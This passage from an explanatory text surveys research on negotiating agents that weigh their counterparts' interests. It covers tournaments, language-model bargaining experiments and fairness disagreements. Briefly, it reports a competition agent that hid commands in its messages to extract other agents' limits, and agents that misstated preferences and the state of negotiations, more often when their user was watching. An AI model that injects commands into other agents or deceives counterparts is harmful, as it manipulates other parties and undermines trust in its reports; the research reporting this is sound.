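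Self-interest earns A more than unconditional concern as long as fewer than about 45% of suppliers are stubborn. Above that share, it earns less because too many deals fail. Each side does best by being stubborn with a considerate partner and considerate with a stubborn one, which game theorists call chicken. A population of agents playing this game tends to keep both types, because the more considerate agents it contains, the more a newcomer gains by being stubborn.

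Reciprocity does better than unconditional concern only if enough stubborn suppliers give way. By refusing S, A gives up a certain 30 for a chance of 54, so more than 56% of them would have to move to R. Against a program that never adapts, the refusal simply loses the deal. (A selfish buyer could use the same refusal to push for P, but a supplier has less reason to give way for 30 points than for 60.)

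These figures count only A's gains. A buyer that wants the largest combined gain would consider S only 10 points worse than Q, so by its own standard, being exploited hardly hurts it. That view is reasonable for the charity in the earlier example, which hires people to help them. HerbT+ also came close to unconditional concern at its most social setting, which worked well when delay was harmful. But most companies would mind losing 40 points, and a supplier that got S by holding out has good reason to do so again.

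A can care about B without letting B decide the outcome. Even if B is a selfish supplier, A can propose Q, because Q has the largest Nash product whatever B's motives are, and still refuse to sign S. A then uses its social aim to choose which contract to propose, but how far it moves from its own best result depends on reciprocity.

### The 2021 social agent

The agent that Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues published in 2021 combines the two in roughly this way. It has a target, the lowest utility it currently asks for itself, and switches between five behaviours:

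| Behaviour | When | What it proposes | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly exploring | First 33% of the time | Its own best deals, working down to the target | Nothing |
| Exploratory tit-for-tat | After that, while it knows too little about the opponent | The same | Anything that meets the target |
| Nash optimiser | Once it has received 5% of all possible deals as offers | The deal with the largest estimated Nash product among those that meet the target | Anything at least as good for itself as its own next proposal |
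| Similarity-based tit-for-tat | After 90% of the time, if it has still seen less than 5% | Mostly the deal most like the opponent's best offer, among those that meet the target | Anything that meets the target |
| Eager | Last 0.1% of the time | The best offer the opponent has made | Anything at least as good as that offer |

In the tests, the 5% threshold was 9 different offers in the smallest domain and 180 in the largest. If the opponent keeps repeating the same offers, the agent never passes the threshold.

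Its concessions follow the opponent's, but not offer by offer, because a single offer may be better or worse by accident. The agent divides the opponent's offers into windows of 25. In each window it keeps the fifth that are best for itself and takes their median utility, M. It then compares the latest M with the highest M from any earlier window:

step = min(0.03, M_latest − M_highest)

new target = max(utility of the best offer received, old target − step)

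Suppose the highest earlier median was 0.40 and the latest is 0.42. The opponent has conceded 0.02, so an agent with a target of 0.90 lowers it to 0.88. If the median had jumped to 0.60, the agent would have lowered its target only to 0.87, because it can't lower it by more than 0.03 at a time. An opponent therefore can't win a large concession by suddenly improving its offers. If the latest median is below the highest earlier one, the target rises by the difference, up to a maximum of 1, and the 0.03 limit doesn't apply.

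The target also limits how far the agent can pursue its social aim. With a target of 80 on the running example's scale, buyer A could propose only P. To propose Q, it would have to lower the target to 70, and it lowers the target only when B's offers improve.

The rule measures B's concessions only by how much A gains from them, so a supplier gets credit for giving up something it never wanted, while an honest supplier gets none for a painful concession on a term that A doesn't care about. The agent's estimate of B's utilities could help correct this, but the concession rule doesn't use it.

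In the final moments, the agent accepts the best offer it has received, however firm it has been until then. This last behaviour is the weak point, because a supplier that demands S throughout will get S.

#### The tournament

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues ran the agent against seven successful entrants in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition. Every agent also played a copy of itself, and each pair met 120 times across six domains. The social agent earned an average utility of 0.81 for itself, while its rivals earned between 0.70 and 0.79. Its deals were also closest to the Nash deal, at an average distance of 0.08, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for its rivals.

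It never failed to reach a deal, but the toughest rivals did: TheNegotiator Reloaded failed in 12.5% of its negotiations, HardHeaded in 8.3%, Gahboninho in 5.5% and CUHK Agent in 4.7%. When TheNegotiator Reloaded negotiated with a copy of itself, 26.7% of negotiations failed.

The pairwise results show where the lead came from. Here they are averaged over those four tough agents and over the other three rivals, with each agent's meetings with its own copy included:

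| Agent | Overall | Against the four tough agents | Against the three softer agents | Against the social agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social agent | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| CUHK Agent | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Gahboninho | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| HardHeaded | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| AgentK | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| TheNegotiator Reloaded | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
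| IAmHaggler2012 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| IAmHaggler2011 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The social agent earned about the same against every opponent. Tough agents earned much more than it did against soft opponents, but much less against each other. The social agent won because half of its rivals were tough, and it would have lost to the tough agents in a softer population.

The social agent's lead depended on a single opponent, CUHK Agent, against which it earned 0.88. It earned no more than 0.81 against anyone else. Without CUHK Agent in the tournament, Gahboninho would have come first with 0.81 and the social agent second with 0.80.

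### Does being social pay?

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues also asked which agent a purely self-interested principal would choose when everyone can choose freely. They treated the average results for each pair of agents as the payoffs of a game and found a single equilibrium in which neither side randomises. In it, one side uses the social agent and earns 0.77, and the other uses TheNegotiator Reloaded and earns 0.82. They conclude that a social strategy can be an efficient choice even for self-interested agents.

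The social agent is by far the best reply to TheNegotiator Reloaded, against which no other agent earns more than 0.64. But two social agents earn 0.79 each, and either principal could get 0.82 by switching to a tough agent. The game therefore has the same structure as chicken, where one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and using the social agent corresponds to swerving. There are also four equilibria in which the sides randomise. In three of them, both sides use the social agent more than any other, but still mix it with at least one tough agent.

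The setting also favoured agents that always reach a deal, because a failed negotiation was worth zero to both sides and delay carried no penalty. If each side had instead had an alternative worth 0.5 and nothing else had changed, TheNegotiator Reloaded would have gained about 0.06 from its failed negotiations, and both it and CUHK Agent would have drawn level with the social agent at 0.81. This is only a rough indication of how much the results depend on failure being worth zero, since agents would also bid differently if their walk-away values changed.

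The opponents date from 2010 to 2012. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues left out later entrants because these specialised in other problems, such as negotiations among several parties. They also excluded agents that learn from one negotiation to the next. A learning opponent such as ChargingBoul, which adapts to opponents it has met before, might have discovered that the social agent accepts almost any offer at the last moment.

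### Mixed pairings with people and language models

People punish a selfish agent by walking away, which a program may not do. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to divide books, hats and balls through conversation, then had each one negotiate with about 100 people. Each side could earn up to 10 points, or nothing if they didn't agree. Some agents were rewarded only for their own points. Others, designed to be fair, lost 0.75 points of reward for every point of difference between the two sides, whoever was ahead.

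The training partners differed too. One was a model that imitated human conversations. Most of those had ended in agreement, so the model accepted even terrible deals. The others were agents already trained to be fair or selfish.

| Agent | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (three versions) | 5.8 to 6.0 | 5.6 to 5.9 | 5% to 6% |
| Selfish, trained with the imitation model | 5.6 | 4.7 | 20% |
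| Selfish, trained with a fair partner | 5.2 | 4.6 | 24% |
| Selfish, trained with a selfish partner | 5.9 | 6.2 | 10% |

Selfishness did not significantly raise the agents' own scores. People scored fewer points with the selfish agents than with the fair ones, except in the last row. The agent in that row had trained with a partner that wouldn't give way, so it had learned that demanding too much leads to no deal. It gave people slightly more than the fair agents did. The networks were primitive by today's standards, but the result helps explain why reciprocity can work. A selfish party that regularly meets refusal has a reason to look for deals that the other side likes.

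#### One fair agent and one aggressive agent

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, October 2026) compared all four combinations of fair and aggressive language-model agents. One agent bargained for self-driving cars and the other for human drivers over how to share a road. In each of up to five rounds, both named the share they claimed, and they had a deal once the claims added up to no more than the whole road. Each extra round reduced the value of the result by 10%. If they never agreed, the road was split in proportion to the number of vehicles on each side. Gemma3-12B, a small model, played both agents in 1,080 trials, of which 69.4% ended in agreement.

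| Agents | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Both fair | 99.6% |
| Fair agent for self-driving cars, aggressive agent for human drivers | 85% |
| Fair agent for human drivers, aggressive agent for self-driving cars | 63% |
| Both aggressive | 31% |

One fair agent was enough to at least double the rate of agreement. The two mixed pairings agreed at different rates, but the aggressive agent's instructions were a little harsher in the one that agreed less often. There it was told to maximise its share "even if this harms" the other side, so the wording may account for some of the difference. Agreement rates also don't show which side made the concessions, and a fair agent that gave way every time would produce a high rate too.

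How the negotiations unfolded is more useful to a designer. Zhou and colleagues counted how often an agent responded by claiming more when the other pressed or dismissed it. This happened at least once in all 330 failed negotiations but in only 2.7% of the successful ones. Failed negotiations ran for all five rounds, so there were more opportunities for it, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

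The agents' tone was a much poorer guide than their claims to whether a negotiation would succeed. After one agent pressed the other for a concession, the other pressed back 43% of the time in successful negotiations and 42% of the time in failed ones. But the agent under pressure lowered its claim 52% of the time in successful negotiations and 24% of the time in failed ones.

#### An ethical agent facing a biased one

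*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) studies two language-model agents that allocate intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines and nursing hours among eight hospital patients. One agent consults documents on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. The other has no such guidance. In the harder version, the other agent is worse than selfish, because it has been instructed to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need. Over three rounds, each agent proposes an allocation, justifies it, criticises the other's and then submits a final version.

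The ethical agent contested the biased agent's proposals and restored some access for the patients they had neglected. This reduced the other agent's bias but didn't eliminate it. Chaki and colleagues also found that the final joint allocation could meet fairness standards that neither agent's own proposal met. The ethical agents had biases too, and didn't reliably follow the theory they had been given.

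The experiment used Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which are well behind current models, so stronger agents might be more persuasive or harder to persuade. But a designer shouldn't rely on argument to make a counterpart considerate. If either side can refuse a deal, the ethical agent can at least block the worst allocations. If the biased agent has the final say, the ethical agent may get only a partial improvement.

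#### Warmth and dominance

The largest experiment so far concerns being pleasant, which is different from caring about the other side's result. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition led by MIT researchers in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They met in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer, and another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

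Warm agents reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue for another, they also earned more points overall and created more joint value. But in completed deals alone, warm agents earned less than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more while somewhat reducing the joint result. The 2021 tournament showed the same pattern. The accommodating side gets worse terms but reaches more deals, and whether the extra deals make up for the worse terms depends on how much it loses when a negotiation fails.

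The two traits varied independently, so an agent could be both friendly and firm. The overall winner had instructions to prepare thoroughly, work out its limits and analyse the other side before making an offer. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, and then pressed them for terms close to their limits. Its counterparts' satisfaction was in the lowest 4%. A considerate agent is an easy target if its limits are written only in its instructions, because the kind of message that extracts those limits could also change them.

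#### Models that give too much

Language models may be vulnerable even when the other side uses no tricks. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The players were 216 people, two language models from 2024, and a program that estimated the others' values from their answers and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

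In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the language models tended to offer more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted. The estimating program asked for more than it offered and was often refused, but it still achieved the most, 74% to 80% across the different versions.

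Qian and colleagues warn that more demanding counterparts could exploit the models' generosity. They also suggest that people may bargain harder once they learn that they are dealing with one of these models. However, every group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment shows three bargaining styles but not how they would fare against each other. Newer models may also be less generous. A designer who tests an agent only against copies of itself would never see it exploited, because each copy receives as much generosity as it gives.

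### Why professed concern is weak evidence

It would help if caring parties could identify themselves. They can't do so with words alone, since a selfish supplier can say the same things, but one might expect a gesture that requires a sacrifice to be more convincing.

Blumberg (2019), in *Payment Between Friends*, finds that even a costly gesture can fail to prove that someone is an altruist. In his model, two partners each care about the other to some degree, and one of them sets the price for a future service before either knows who will need it and who will provide it. The gesture he considers is charging nothing, which looks generous.

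He proves that, at least when the costs and benefits of the service are evenly spread, there is no equilibrium in which only the more altruistic type charges nothing. A reputation for altruism can be useful because it affects how willingly the other partner helps. But a price of zero also prevents some worthwhile exchanges, and part of that loss falls on the other partner. The selfish type cares less about the other partner's loss, so it gains more from charging nothing and would do so whenever an altruist would do it to earn the reputation.

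Choosing to exchange help for free can even be a sign of selfishness. In one of Blumberg's examples, the other partner is very altruistic, with a concern weight of 0.8. A selfish partner (0.1) chooses a price of zero because it expects to receive more help than it gives, while a more caring one (0.5) sets a price of 0.5.

The same logic applies to the four contracts. Suppose A offers Q to a supplier it believes is caring and holds out for P with any other. If A believes B is caring, B gets 50 instead of 30 and A loses 25. A selfish supplier therefore values the reputation at 20 points, while a supplier with a concern weight of 0.5 values it at only 7.5, because it subtracts half of A's loss.

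A gift to A wouldn't distinguish the selfish supplier from the caring one either. The selfish supplier would give as much as 20 points to be believed. The caring one gets back half the value of any gift because it cares about A, but it would still stop at 15. A gift becomes a useful signal when B gains more from being believed than A loses. If B gained 20 points and A lost only 10, the selfish supplier would still stop at 20 but the caring one would go up to 30, so a gift of 25 would identify the caring supplier.

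Blumberg found that a price of zero can signal trust in the *other* partner's altruism. But his example needs extreme beliefs. The trusting type must be at least 99.5% sure that the other is altruistic, and the distrustful type must put the chance at 0.5% or less. His model also covers only one exchange, and he notes that in repeated dealings the partners would learn about each other from their early behavior.

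#### Words, numbers and the presence of a user

Language-model agents give direct evidence that friendly words and firm demands can go together. In the road-sharing experiment, each agent wrote a private note and a public message in every turn. The two expressed the same attitude only 44.5% of the time. When an agent dismissed the other side's position in private but acknowledged it in public, its public claim was lower than its private target in 39.5% of cases. In most cases, then, the softer words came without a softer demand. (The private notes are also generated text, and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.)

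Past conduct is better evidence, but it may not carry over to a new situation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* compared the same agents with and without their own user, played by another language model, in the conversation. It covered 11,200 runs of seven games with eight models. With the user present, agents earned 13.7% more on average, made smaller concessions, and presented a flexible preference as fixed in 17.4% of runs instead of 2.9%. In one run, the user described a figure as a target and not a minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

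Misconduct towards the other side rose from 2.6% of runs to 5.5%. Most of this was false statements about the state of the negotiation, such as overstating how far the other side had moved. The misconduct didn't bring higher payouts, so it looks more like error than deliberate deception. With a user who only ever replied "I'll leave it to you", the rate still rose to 3.7%, but the extra earnings disappeared.

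A counterpart's type can therefore change even when its software doesn't. An agent that bargained gently last month may be firmer today because somebody is watching, and A usually can't see whether anyone is. The payout gains were largest in two games that only divide a fixed amount, so at least some of the extra money probably came from the other side.

### A procedure for an unknown counterpart

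A can't identify B's motives, but it only needs to know whether B answers concessions with concessions, and it can find that out while limiting its losses. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, though the evidence supports its parts to different degrees.

1. Start cooperatively, a little above the contract that A's social aim recommends. If A wants Q, it can propose Q with slightly better payment terms and then give up one of them. This leaves room for B to respond without exposing A to much loss. If both agents can make binding commitments, A can also use conditional disclosure, so that it reveals its preferences only if B does the same.

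2. Cap the concessions that B has not returned. Suppose a share s of suppliers return concessions, and cooperating with one of them is worth G points to A. A can then afford to lose up to s × G / (1 − s) to a supplier that returns nothing. With G at 20, the cap is 20 points if half of suppliers reciprocate, but only 5 if one in five does. Ordinary software should enforce the cap by checking each offer before it goes out, so that a hidden command in B's messages can't remove it.

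3. Watch for returned concessions in B's offers, not its tone. A should check whether the offers are getting better for A and whether, by its counterpart model, they are costing B anything. An improvement that costs B nothing is still welcome, but it says little about what B will do when a concession hurts. Programs that exchange thousands of offers can compare windows of 25, as the 2021 agent does. With only five rounds A has to judge single offers, and should expect to misread some of them.

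4. Withdraw from conceding once B reaches the cap. A should hold its position rather than raise its demands, since claiming more under pressure was the mark of the failed road-sharing negotiations. It must also decide before the deadline whether to sign a bad final offer. In a single deal, S is worth 30 to A and refusing it is worth nothing. If the two will meet again, refusing costs 30 now and gains 40 in every later deal where B proposes Q instead of S. With one more deal to come, that pays only if B is at least 75% likely to change. With five, a 15% chance is enough.

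5. Allow recovery. If B's offers improve again, A should respond at once, in steps small enough that one good offer can't undo the cap. Two reciprocal agents can also get stuck, each waiting for the other to move, after nothing worse than a misread offer. A can set aside a few points of its cap for this and make one small concession after several rounds without movement. Zhou and colleagues describe a negotiation in which one agent dismissed the other's claim in the first round, with the two claims adding up to 105% of the road. In the next round both acknowledged the other's needs and gave up a little, and they had a deal.

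## When both sides want fairness but define it differently

An agent that matches every concession may still refuse a deal that the other side considers fair. Suppose A and B both want a fair contract, and each knows what all four contracts are worth to both of them. A's principal thinks fairness means the largest total value, so A proposes P. B's principal thinks it means making the worse-off side as well off as possible, so B proposes R. Neither side is lying, and learning more about each other's preferences would not help. If both hold out until the deadline, they get nothing.

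In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use the term "normative disagreement" for a clash over which principle to use when choosing among deals that would benefit everybody. They have in mind companies that train their negotiating systems separately and never discuss which principle those systems will follow.

### Why asymmetric games cause the trouble

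Their smallest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert at the same time, and they are rewarded only if they choose the same one.

| | First player | Second player | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A coin toss decides for both | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
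| Different choices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three ways to cooperate is best by one of the aims.

In the symmetric version, Bach is worth 3 and 2 to the players and Stravinsky is worth 2 and 3. If they choose by a coin flip that both can see, each gets 2.5 on average, and no other arrangement gives a larger sum, minimum or product. The players are interchangeable, so every impartial principle (one that ignores who is who) can recommend the coin. In the asymmetric version, the players would be interchangeable only if some outcome were worth 1 and 4, and none is, so impartiality alone no longer determines what they should choose.

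Impartiality still rules out some demands. No impartial principle favours (1, 11) over (15, 10). In the running example, none favours contract S over P either, if the two scales are comparable. Swapping the parties' results in P would give A 30 and B 95, which is better for B than S and no worse for A. An impartial principle ranks P level with its mirror image, so it must rank P above S. A supplier that demands S therefore can't defend it as fair on these figures. But it can still pick whichever defensible principle gives it the best result, and the largest minimum gives it 60.

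### What happened when separately trained agents met

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with small learning agents and two training methods. The first, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), includes no principle of fairness. The agent pursues its own reward but takes into account how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The second, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, requires the designer to choose a social aim. The agent learns a cooperative strategy that maximises this aim, and a punishment that keeps the other agent's reward as low as possible. It switches to the punishment when the other agent departs from cooperative play. Some of these agents maximised the sum of rewards, and others maximised the sum minus a penalty for inequality.

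| Environment | What the agents do | Competing fair outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Choose whether to cooperate or defect | No |
| Coin Game | Collect coins on a grid, where taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other 2 points | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Play the game above many times | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Collect a shared coin together or a private coin alone | Yes |

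In the last game, the shared coin is worth more to one player than to the other. The players get the largest combined total by always taking it together, but agents that dislike inequality sometimes let the player who gains less take a private coin.

The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In the asymmetric games, pairs with the same aim did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different aims did much worse. LOLA agents also failed in Bach or Stravinsky, because different runs had settled on different concerts. An agent can thus acquire an incompatible standard without anybody having chosen one for it. (The LOLA evidence from the asymmetric Coin Game is thinner. Nearly all runs there learned fairly equal outcomes, and the researchers labelled the slightly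 less equal ones utilitarian.)

The tit-for-tat agents had no good response when the other side used a different standard of fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, they didn't treat the other side's choice as a violation and had no way to adapt to it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they sometimes mistook an attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

#### Agents that can switch standards

Stastny and colleagues then gave the agent a set of acceptable aims. The agent starts with one of them and draws again from the set if the other agent seems to be following a different aim. It punishes only real defection. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no aim in common.

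If both agents accept the same two aims and each picks one at random, picking again after every mismatch, they lose one round on average. With ten aims that each call for a different outcome, they would lose nine. A long list is therefore useful mainly if the agent tries the most likely aims first, as Stastny and colleagues suggest.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, a score of 1 means that the result was the best possible by at least one of the two aims, and 0 means that it was no better than complete failure.

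| First agent accepts | Second accepts sum only | Second accepts equality only | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two mismatched pairings, and there flexibility on one side was enough to raise the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91. The other pairing scored 0.92, probably because each agent's principle happened to favour the other player, so neither took anything the other would punish. Companies can't count on that, since each has reason to prefer a principle that favours itself.

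The method also needs full knowledge of preferences. The tit-for-tat agents use the other side's rewards in training and again during play, because without them they can't tell whether the other side is cheating or has a different idea of fairness. Suppose A overestimates the value of every contract to B by 15 points. A then calculates that P has the largest sum and that Q has the largest minimum and the largest Nash product. B's honest proposal of R fits none of these aims, so A may punish it as greed. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that common knowledge of rewards may be unrealistic.

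### What flexibility costs

A flexible agent ends up following a rigid one. If A accepts any of the three aims and B accepts only the largest minimum, they sign R, and B gets 60 instead of the 50 it would get from the Nash product. B may be sincere, but a supplier with no principles could make the same demand. The more aims A accepts, the more B can gain by insisting on its favourite.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better design can't remove this trade-off. Suppose each player of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game follows the fairness principle that favors it, and each principle has a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing alone. When the two principles clash, the second player can't get more than 1, because otherwise it would have gained by departing alone from the pair with the largest total payoff. By the same argument, the first player can't get more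 than 2. If two agents do better than 2 and 1 in such a clash, a counterpart could exploit at least one of them. A coin toss would have given the players 3 and 1.5 on average.

Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a compromise that doesn't reward stubbornness. An agent may accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if the other side also gets less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair. Suppose A thinks Q is fair and B thinks R is. If A accepted R, B would gain 10 points by insisting on it. They could instead agree on a binding lottery with a 36% chance of Q, a 53% chance of R and an 11% chance of no deal. The lottery is worth 54 points to A and 50 to B, so each gets the amount the other considers fair for it. B would also get 50 under Q, so it gains nothing by claiming that R is fairer.

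A reader suggested this compromise in reply to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's own version reduces B's share a little further with each step away from A's fair deal, so B loses by skewing its idea of fairness. Both versions waste some of the possible gain. They also require binding commitments, because two parties whose lottery came out as "no deal" would immediately want to try again.

Another approach protects each side's minimum without any agreement about fairness. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their demands clash. For example, suppose two assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. One time is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each.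 If both assistants insist on their own principal's favourite, there is no meeting, so both principals gain if the assistants fall back on the third time.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about what the parties believe, each party does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it would receive in any Pareto-optimal outcome. For A and B, that is 30 each. This guaranteed payoff is low, though better than nothing, and it depends on programs that can verify each other's code and don't punish a willingness to renegotiate.

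### Fairness habits of language models

Developers seldom give a language model an explicit social aim for bargaining, but models may bring habits that have a similar effect. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models talked and then drew on a common stock of resources for their private projects. If together they took more than the stock contained, both earned nothing. In 12.5% of rounds, the two models asked for equal amounts of a resource, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result.

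Equal splitting looks more like a shortcut than a principle. When the researchers showed one pair of models both sides' projects, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds. A real commitment to equality would presumably have survived that change. The models also rarely took turns, which was the obvious fair solution. The researchers had designed the scenarios so that the best joint result could favour either side equally, so taking turns would have worked much like a coin toss. In games that repeated the same scenario, the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and the rate of sustained turn-taking over four rounds was 2.2%.

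Full knowledge removed only part of the loss. It raised joint earnings from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, but the share of rounds with the best possible result went from 52.9% to 50.0%. The models stuck to a poor early plan twice as often as before and broke agreements about as often. A designer who sees two considerate agents fail should therefore check for these ordinary faults before blaming a clash of principles.

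Models from different companies did not clash as Stastny and colleagues' agents had. When goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the maximum, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played a copy of itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models' different habits helped. But nobody had trained these models on rival aims, so the result is weak evidence against the problem. It also may not be clear from an agreement whose standard prevailed. When Liang and Xu paired leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in supply negotiations, the results were very lopsided.

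Chaki and colleagues came closer to testing normative disagreement directly in the hospital experiment. One agent followed one of six ethical theories, but they never gave its counterpart a rival theory. A better test would use two agents that follow rival theories and both fully know the patients' needs.

### Settling on a common standard

#### Letting the platform or the developer decide

A marketplace can build one standard of fairness into its software. Singh, whose recommender aims to give each party a minimum share, argues that training can't reliably make agents fair and that the system should enforce its constraints while it runs. This is probably the most dependable method where one operator controls the negotiation. The operator still has to choose between A's principle and B's, and the choice may go largely unnoticed. For example, *From Chats to Markets* uses a Nash product of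 0.20 as its cutoff for fair and efficient deals. If the two shares add up to 1, that cutoff allows splits as uneven as 72 to 28. Someone who cares about the worse-off party might choose a different cutoff.

Developers can also train agents to share a standard. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to negotiate with a frozen copy of itself over moral and practical dilemmas. The copies had opposed priorities, such as low cost and high quality. Another model scored each final solution by a single objective, and a failed negotiation scored zero. During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers caution that faster agreement may reflect premature compromise. Both copies also served the same objective, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would fare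 if two companies had trained them on different objectives.

#### Agreeing before anyone knows what suits them

A and B could choose a principle before they learn which one favours them. The philosopher John Rawls made this idea famous. *Justice After Identity* (2026) recounts how he asked people to choose the principles of society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their class, race, gender, talents and religion.

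The veil prevents self-serving choices, but the two sides can still disagree. Suppose two companies must pick a contract before a coin decides which will be the buyer. P gives each an average of 62.5, more than any other contract, so a company that cares only about the average picks P. A cautious company picks R, because even the worse role gets 54. Real companies also usually know their roles in advance. A retailer that expects to have more at stake than its suppliers in most deals can predict that choosing the contract with the largest sum will favour it. The method should work better for two firms that buy from each other, or for a long series of deals whose details are still unknown.

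#### Looking for overlap

If the parties can't agree on one principle, each can list the ones it would accept. This resembles Rosenschein and Genesereth's offer groups, with principles in place of deals. Suppose A lists the largest sum and the Nash product, and B lists the largest minimum and the Nash product. Both lists include the Nash product, so they sign Q, the deal that maximizes it.

B might shorten its list to the largest minimum, hoping that A's list includes it. If A accepts both of B's principles and the platform picks one at random, B gains 5 points on average by shortening its list, because it then gets R for certain. If A accepts the Nash product but not the largest minimum, B loses 50. B therefore gains on average only if it is more than 91% sure that A accepts the largest minimum. A gains on average from dropping the Nash product if it is more than 85% sure that B accepts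 the largest sum. Sealed lists make such bluffs risky, because neither side can find out how flexible the other is and then insist on its preferred principle.

Bargaining theorists have asked which principle parties would name if they chose strategically. In a procedure van Damme analysed in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each party names a rule for dividing the gains. If the rules disagree, neither party may claim more than its own rule gave it, and they apply the rules again to the remaining deals. Van Damme found that the Nash product is the best rule to name, but he considered only rules that don't depend on the units of utility. This excludes maximising the sum of utilities or the smallest utility. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, reached the same conclusion with a different game that allows every rule and any number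 of parties. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's procedure can miss Pareto-optimal outcomes, and proposed a modified version that avoids this.

These results give a designer some reason to make the Nash product the default on any list. But A and B would first have to accept the procedure, and they could disagree about that too.

#### Stating values and reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment*, the 2025 proposal for commitments to values, would have agents name their principles and explain them. B's ranking shows that it prefers R to P, but not why. B may care about the worse-off party because its own margins are thin and one bad contract could ruin it. A may care about the total because the two companies compete together against other supply chains. Once they know each other's reasons, they could settle on the largest total that leaves B at least 50, which is Q. The proposal also suggests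 that agents ask whether they could justify an agreement to each party and to the institutions that would enforce it.

Some evidence suggests that people accept a shared standard other than their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes a study in which a representative sample of Americans explained and compared the values that should guide ChatGPT's answers to difficult personal questions. Of the participants, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win. But they had no money at stake, and a supplier with 30 points to lose might be harder to satisfy.

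The proposal doesn't yet show how to guarantee that such commitments lead to cooperation, and false claims of principle remain a problem. A selfish supplier could easily make one here, because a sincere egalitarian would also ask for R rather than P or Q. Even a sincere declaration may predict behaviour poorly. Chaki and colleagues' agent scored 5.17 on expected survival, the utilitarian measure, when it followed documents on utilitarianism, but 5.54 when it followed documents on prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the disadvantaged.

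Before relying on B's stated principle, A can ask B to commit to it for a series of contracts, including some in which A would be the worse-off party. An egalitarian supplier should agree to give way in those contracts. A selfish one would have to weigh its gain from R against its later losses, but if B expects always to be the weaker party, it would lose nothing by promising.
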